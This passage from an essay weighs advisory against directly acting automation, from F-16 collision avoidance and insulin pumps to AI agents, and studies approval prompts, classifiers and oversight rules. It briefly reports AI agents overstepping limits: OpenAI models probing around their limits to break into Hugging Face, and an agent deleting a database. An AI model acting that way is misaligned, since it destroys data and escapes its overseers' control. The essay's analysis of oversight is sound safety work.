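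The best later evidence comes from two sites outside Google. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre algorithm and alternated it daily with a standard controller for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and demand. Under the AI, cooling used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the test was stricter, and engineers had tuned the standard controller beforehand.

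The project also revealed a disadvantage of direct control. An automatic filter can't use unwritten knowledge the way a person reviewing advice can. Facility managers could easily recognise a problem when they saw it, but had great difficulty listing every possible problem in advance. The final system had 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements, and at times no command satisfied them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the agent handed control back to the standard controller when it had no safe action.

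Direct control hasn't replaced advice in this industry. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. News items on Phaidra's page *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* describe agents for liquid cooling and a product that gives insights to operators. One customer deployed the product for operators in September 2026.

### Warnings and automatic recovery in the F-16

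Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot is often disoriented, or has fainted because a tight turn drained blood from the brain. A programme manager told Air Force Magazine that the US Air Force first tried warnings, fitting six different systems over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

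Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that a pilot may misread a warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre, and that an unconscious pilot can't respond at all. In tests, pilots chose to pull up about 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late. A warning has to come earlier than that to give pilots time to notice it, understand it and react, but at that point they don't yet want it.

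The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which entered service in 2014, avoids this problem by acting itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control. Its designers ranked three rules: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because needless maneuvers would be dangerous, and pilots would turn the system off.

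An instructor in Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes watching a student pass out and the student's aircraft fall from over three miles to below 4,400 feet before it recovered. Auto-GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the system's makers, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that the US Navy was set to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

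This wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the conscious pilots might have recovered by themselves. But no warning could have saved the unconscious student. Overtrust remains a worry, as Lyons and colleagues point out that pilots who expect Auto-GCAS to rescue them may fly more aggressively.

### Automated insulin

Randomised trials offer firmer evidence. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can make their blood sugar dangerously low. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a six-month trial of 168 people who all had an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. One group used the sensor's readings to adjust their own insulin, while an algorithm adjusted it automatically for the other group.

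Time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61% to 71% with automatic delivery, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it. The automatic group also spent less time with low blood sugar than the other group, so the benefit didn't come from simply giving more insulin. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* found much the same in a smaller trial, in which 36 adults used each method for 12 days. They spent 69% of the time in range with automatic delivery and 61% without it, and 1.6% of the time below range with it and 3.5% without.

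Automatic insulin delivery also helps in type 2 diabetes. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, over conventional delivery. Part of that larger gain may come from better equipment rather than automation.

A likely reason for the benefit is that the system can act while the person sleeps. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 96 readings in eight hours, and a sleeping person can't act on any of them. But the control group in the six-month trial got information, not dose recommendations from the same algorithm, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from direct action and how much from better calculation. The trial also covered at most 84 person-years, far too few to detect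 a fatal fault that occurs once in 10,000 person-years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, a warning would have been safer than direct action. The aircraft's MCAS flight-control system relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

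The same false readings set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the pilot's control column. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. The stick shaker kept vibrating, but the crew turned off the motor that MCAS was using to lower the nose and flew on to their destination. The false warning was distracting, but they could safely ignore it. To stop MCAS, however, a crew had to work out what was happening while the aircraft dived, and the manual didn't describe the system.

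Boeing limited MCAS rather than turning it into an advisory system. The revised version compares the aircraft's two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the column. Auto-GCAS had similar protections from the start, since its first rule was to do no harm.

### What systems without machine learning can show

Only the cooling systems learned from data. Auto-GCAS uses a terrain map and a prediction of the aircraft's path, the insulin systems use preset models of how glucose changes, and MCAS followed fixed rules. These three examples are still good evidence on whether a person can respond in time, what happens if nobody does, and how much damage one faulty sensor can cause, because none of those things depends on how the software reached its output.

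These older systems are poor evidence of how learned models behave in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers tested Auto-GCAS through 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, but it performs only one task, while a general-purpose agent may do something new every hour. The older systems also could not look for ways around their limits, whereas OpenAI's models did so when they broke into Hugging Face.

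Advice was not always safer than direct action in these cases. Direct action did better where people were too slow or absent, doing nothing was dangerous, and the system had a narrow job within firm limits. Advice would have done better where the system's input was wrong and people could safely ignore the advice. There are few cases, though, and the organisations that built the systems reported several of the successes themselves.

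### When supervisors lose their skills

Direct control works better if a person can take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automatic systems handle the routine work and leave the unusual failures to people, who then need more skill than before but have had less practice.

Supervisors can also lose track of what the machine is doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task. People who had kept more control understood the situation better, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide what to do after the automated aid failed. This is evidence in favour of advice, because someone who makes each decision has a reason to follow events.

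The consequences can be fatal. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. All 228 people on board died. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US safety group for private and other non-airline flying warned that reliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground, which are the kind of crash that Auto-GCAS prevents.

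Limiting AI to advice doesn't fully solve this problem. In the colonoscopy study, doctors made every decision themselves, yet their detection rate without AI fell after AI became routine. Direct control can weaken manual skill and awareness as well as the judgement that advice can weaken. In the 36-person insulin trial, the automatic system ran only about 90% of the time, so users still had to know how to manage their own insulin.

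Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and it may not cost much. If the pumping station ran without AI for one day a month, it would give up about 3% of the AI's savings. Practising for unusual failures is harder, because a quiet day of manual pumping won't produce them.

### Tools, oracles and sovereigns

AI researchers have debated whether advice is safer than direct action when the machines are far more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started much of this debate with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that studied the dangers of such machines. Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool shows the user its result, the likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool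 in this sense because it finds a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected tools, an apparently safer option.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that explaining a plan is much harder than displaying a route. A driver can see on a map whether a route goes to the right city, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to choose which to show. To choose well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and giving it one is much of the original safety problem. This objection challenges the premise that a person can tell good advice from bad.

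The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided AI systems into finer categories in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues a broad goal without waiting for commands. At the pumping station, an oracle would say how to meet the evening peak in demand, a genie would fill the tank when told to, and a sovereign would keep the town supplied in whatever way it chose.

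Bostrom thought that an oracle would be easier to confine than a genie or a sovereign, but that it could still give enormous power to whoever controls it, and that person might misuse that power. He also warned that a powerful search for answers can find solutions that nobody intended. In one experiment he cites, an automated search for an oscillator circuit produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. That circuit was harmless, but people may use a more unusual and complicated solution before they notice what is wrong with it.

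### Why advisers turn into agents

Even if advice is safer, organisations may not limit AI systems to giving it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will turn AI tools that only advise into agents that act, for two reasons. Agents are more useful commercially, because a person who has to approve every action slows the system down. Agents can also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

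The cooling projects support both points. Google's operators asked for the AI to control the cooling directly, to save them work. Luo and colleagues then found that their model could learn little about the effects of different settings from the rule-based controller's historical data, because that controller had rarely varied them. The AI tried a wider range of settings when it was in control, which produced much more informative data. The growing share of action tools in downloads is also consistent with the commercial argument.

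But these pressures don't make the outcome inevitable. Phaidra still sells advice, and a utility that would have to pay for the damage if a town flooded has a strong reason to keep an approval step, which laws can also require. Gwern's argument is more convincing as a warning that an organisation can't assume a system that only gives advice today will remain limited to advice. The change may need only a short program that sends each recommendation straight to the equipment.

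### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues revived the case for advisers in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to deceive or manipulate the people it advises.

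The proposal goes further than Karnofsky's tool because it tries to remove the system's motive to choose its words to get a result, which a system can have even with no control over machinery. If it worked, the premise that the system can affect the world only through a person would be more plausible. An honest forecast could still change the outcome. A partial remedy, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed for oracles, is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

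It is unclear whether developers can train a highly capable system that has no goals, or whether such a system could compete with agents that learn by acting. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but a design alone doesn't answer either question. Gwern's objection also still applies, because a user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have software carry out each answer. The software and model together would be an agent, even if the model had no goals.

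Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest using the system as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. That might well make the agent safer, but the guardrail could block the wrong thing, as an automated defence against intruders could. If the guardrail stopped an agent from starting pump 1 after pump 2 had failed, the town could run out of water.

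## Matching oversight to the form of action

Neither advice nor direct action is safer in every job, so an organisation has to choose its oversight action by action. An approval step makes sense for a large payment, but it would be fatal in an F-16 diving towards the ground and a waste of time for a spelling correction. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Can somebody undo the action, and at what cost?
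- How soon does harm follow a mistake?
- How many people or machines does the mistake reach?
- Would anyone notice it?
- Could a person who looked at the action tell that it was wrong?

If an action is easy to undo, people can usually check it afterwards, and a mistake does harm only until they correct it. But they have to notice the mistake before the last clean backup expires.

An action that does harm quickly may still be able to wait for approval. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, but the deletion could have waited a week for approval. Recovering an aircraft can't wait at all, so its designers had to build in the safeguards beforehand.

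An action that affects many people or machines should be tried on a few of them first. So should an action that an agent will repeat many times, because a small mistake repeated across 40,000 customer records does far more damage than a single one.

If nobody would notice a mistake, the organisation needs either a person who checks a sample of the AI's work or a measurement that doesn't come from the AI. Without one of these, being able to undo the action helps little.

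An approval step helps only if the approver can tell a good action from a bad one. If nobody can, people may be able to try the action in a small, reversible way and judge the result, as Google's operators did with the cooling recommendations. Otherwise, the organisation should rely on fixed limits or not give the job to AI.

### Four edits to one database

Suppose the water utility gives an agent a tool that changes one value in a database. All four tasks in the table use this tool, so they have the same form. Without an approval step, all four are direct action.

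| Edit | Undoing it | Time to harm | Reach | Who would notice | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling in the repair log | Retype the word | No harm likely | A few readers | The next reader | Anyone |
| Move a technician's visit to Thursday | Move it back, until the day | Days | One pump | The technician | The scheduler |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The bank may not recover the money | The next payment run | Every later payment to that supplier | The supplier, weeks later | A clerk who phones the supplier |
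| Lower the chlorine target for drinking water | Impossible once people fall ill | Hours or days | The whole town | Perhaps nobody until people fall ill | A water chemist |

The agent can correct the log by itself as long as the database keeps the old version. It can move the visit if it sends the technician and the scheduler a message that lets either of them reverse the change. Before the bank details are changed, a clerk should phone the supplier on a number the utility already had, because the clerk can't tell the supplier's new account from a fraudster's just by looking at the screen. For the chlorine, the utility needs a chemist's approval, a minimum dose that the agent can't change, and a separate sensor.

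A single rule for all four would work badly. Requiring a person to approve every edit would make the clerk click through hundreds of spelling corrections to reach one edit to bank details. With no approval at all, the town's water would depend on the agent never making a mistake.

Limiting the agent to advice wouldn't be enough either. A night operator with no training in chemistry might accept a recommendation to lower the chlorine. That recommendation therefore needs more oversight than the spelling correction, even though the agent makes the correction directly.

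### What the frameworks ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). If a system identifies people remotely from faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police and border uses.

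Article 14 sets no separate duties for advice and for action. The closest it comes is a clause on automation bias, quoted in *Article 14 human oversight*. Under this clause, overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, "in particular" one that provides information or recommendations. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. The two-person rule is more promising because it requires a definite check before the output takes effect.

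These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

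In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, each defined by the role of the agent's user.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Makes suggestions and acts only on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
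| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views | Sends comments, pauses it, requests changes |
| Approver | Does everything except what it can't resolve or what has serious consequences | Approves or rejects, supplies passwords |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

At the lowest level of autonomy, where the user is the operator, the agent only advises. It may propose a step but doesn't carry it out until the user approves. At the higher levels, the agent acts by itself at least some of the time. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent can still ask before each step.

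They also recognise that an approver may provide little protection. Suppose a safety test finds that one agent can earn money by itself and another can't, but only because it needs a user to click "approve". The two are about equally risky if users will click. The roles also leave out someone the utility needs to review the agent's edits the next morning and reverse the bad ones.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) built on these roles in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which guides organisations that deploy agents. The framework condenses the roles to four, from "agent proposes, human operates" to "agent operates, human observes". These separate advice from action, as do the framework's risk factors, which distinguish agents that can only read data from agents that can change it. The framework also counts access to outside services as a risk,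 so it doesn't treat reading as harmless.

The January version of the framework also covers reversibility, the scope of an agent's actions and the tolerance for error in the job. Its list of risk factors, which it calls non-exhaustive, has no entry for how fast harm follows or whether anyone would notice. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- those with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data
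- those that nobody can reverse, such as payments
- unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the typical length
- any that the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain price.

Requests for approval should be short and clear, without long logs, and organisations should regularly audit whether their reviewers are effective. The audits matter most because an approval step can fail without anyone noticing. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with case studies and new material on automation bias and multi-agent systems, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA made further changes on 5 June.

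### How many reviewers it takes

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. A simple formula gives the staff required:

reviewers = actions per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If the utility's agents take 600 actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, an hour of the agents' work takes five hours to review. A single reviewer would have only six seconds per action, so the utility needs five reviewers working at once without pause, or six who each review for 50 minutes of every hour. Keeping five posts filled around the clock would take 21 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

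Five reviewers might not catch many harmful actions either. Each would check 120 actions an hour. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would see one about every eight hours, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones.

The utility could have software select 5% of the actions, such as payments and deletions, for a person to review. That leaves 30 an hour, so one reviewer can spend two minutes on each. If the selection includes 80% of the harmful actions, about one in 60 of the reviewed actions is harmful. The other 20% of harmful actions go ahead without review, so the selection rules should ensure, as far as possible, that somebody can undo them.

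Field data suggest that such a selection could be small. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's developer interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the utility's agents would take about five irreversible actions an hour, and one reviewer could spend ten minutes on each. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Claude saw each call in isolation. It might also class a change of bank details as reversible, because somebody can retype the old account number.

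A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review results later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is presumably partly because a complex task has more steps to approve.

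### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's February study covered everyone who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

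Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be partly right, but users don't necessarily interrupt as a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

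The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code paused to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the model is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Code's permission prompts protected people poorly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts, though it doesn't give the number of prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, but many users had found ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

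To find out what people miss, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a software classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

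According to the published counts, combining the two checks would have added little protection. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring commands to pass both checks would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own data may do better. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocks safe commands. Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation doesn't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison wants more independent testing and would rather run agents without access to anything that could do serious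 harm.

People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans appear less often and concern the user's own goals, so they are probably easier to judge than lines of code. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers by reviewing plans.

In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

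Anthropic also argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company sells AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data do support the conclusion for routine commands. The data don't support removing a clerk who phones a supplier, because the call gives the clerk information that isn't on the screen.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

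The researcher Ben Green made a more fundamental criticism in 2022, after reviewing 41 policy documents from around the world. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green and other critics find little evidence that people can reliably oversee AI systems, and worry that oversight serves to legitimise flawed ones. Ironically, developers often build a system because human experts make mistakes, and then the same experts have to catch the system's mistakes.

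A council, for instance, might not risk letting an unreliable program cut off people's housing benefit on its own. The same program may look acceptable if a clerk has to approve each decision, even if the clerk has three minutes per case and catches few errors. When somebody wrongly loses their benefit, the council can blame the clerk. The critics therefore want evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on their oversight.

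One reply is that human oversight fails under particular conditions, which organisations can identify and change. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. The first two resemble the test of whether somebody could knowingly refuse. The other two cover people who could refuse but don't, such as someone whose attention drifts while watching a fleet of driverless cars that almost never need intervention.

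Sterz and colleagues also describe a way to divide work between software and a person, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. The software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set.

Gaube and colleagues respond by spreading oversight over several layers. A radiologist might correct one report, a developer might look for declining accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model. This lets people find and fix problems that can't be seen in any single case. When they applied their template to a hiring system, Gaube and colleagues found that having two official overseers could leave neither feeling responsible. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches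 carries the same risk if each person assumes the other has checked the match properly.

This layered approach partly answers Green. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which a signature alone can't do. But they tested their template on four examples for practicality and didn't measure whether harm fell. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents.

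Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, questions whether people should monitor AI constantly. Herrmann proposes that they intervene occasionally and temporarily, after which the system resumes. For example, a driver might pause an automatic parking manoeuvre while children walk past. If people have to intervene all the time, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

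One of Herrmann's examples fits the pumping station. Software predicts that a pump will fail, but the operator doubts it, gets a spare ready and lets the pump run to test the prediction. The operator could also raise the alarm threshold for a while, after checking that the higher threshold would still have caught earlier failures. Interventions like these teach the operator when to trust the software, which clicking "approve" doesn't. But somebody has to notice a reason to intervene, and Herrmann argues for the design without reporting a trial of it.

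The AI Act doesn't allow human oversight to substitute for a sound system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant for the risks that remain. This also weakens the charge that the law uses people to excuse bad software, but only if regulators enforce the other requirements as strictly as the oversight requirement.

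Green's criticism is right about rules that count a person's presence as protection, and the results from the 1,053 testers strengthen it. It is less persuasive against oversight that has passed a test. Before the agent gets access to supplier records, a manager at the water utility could plant 50 false changes of bank details among real ones. If the clerks catch only 7, the utility shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, and should keep the agent out of those records until it has a check that works.
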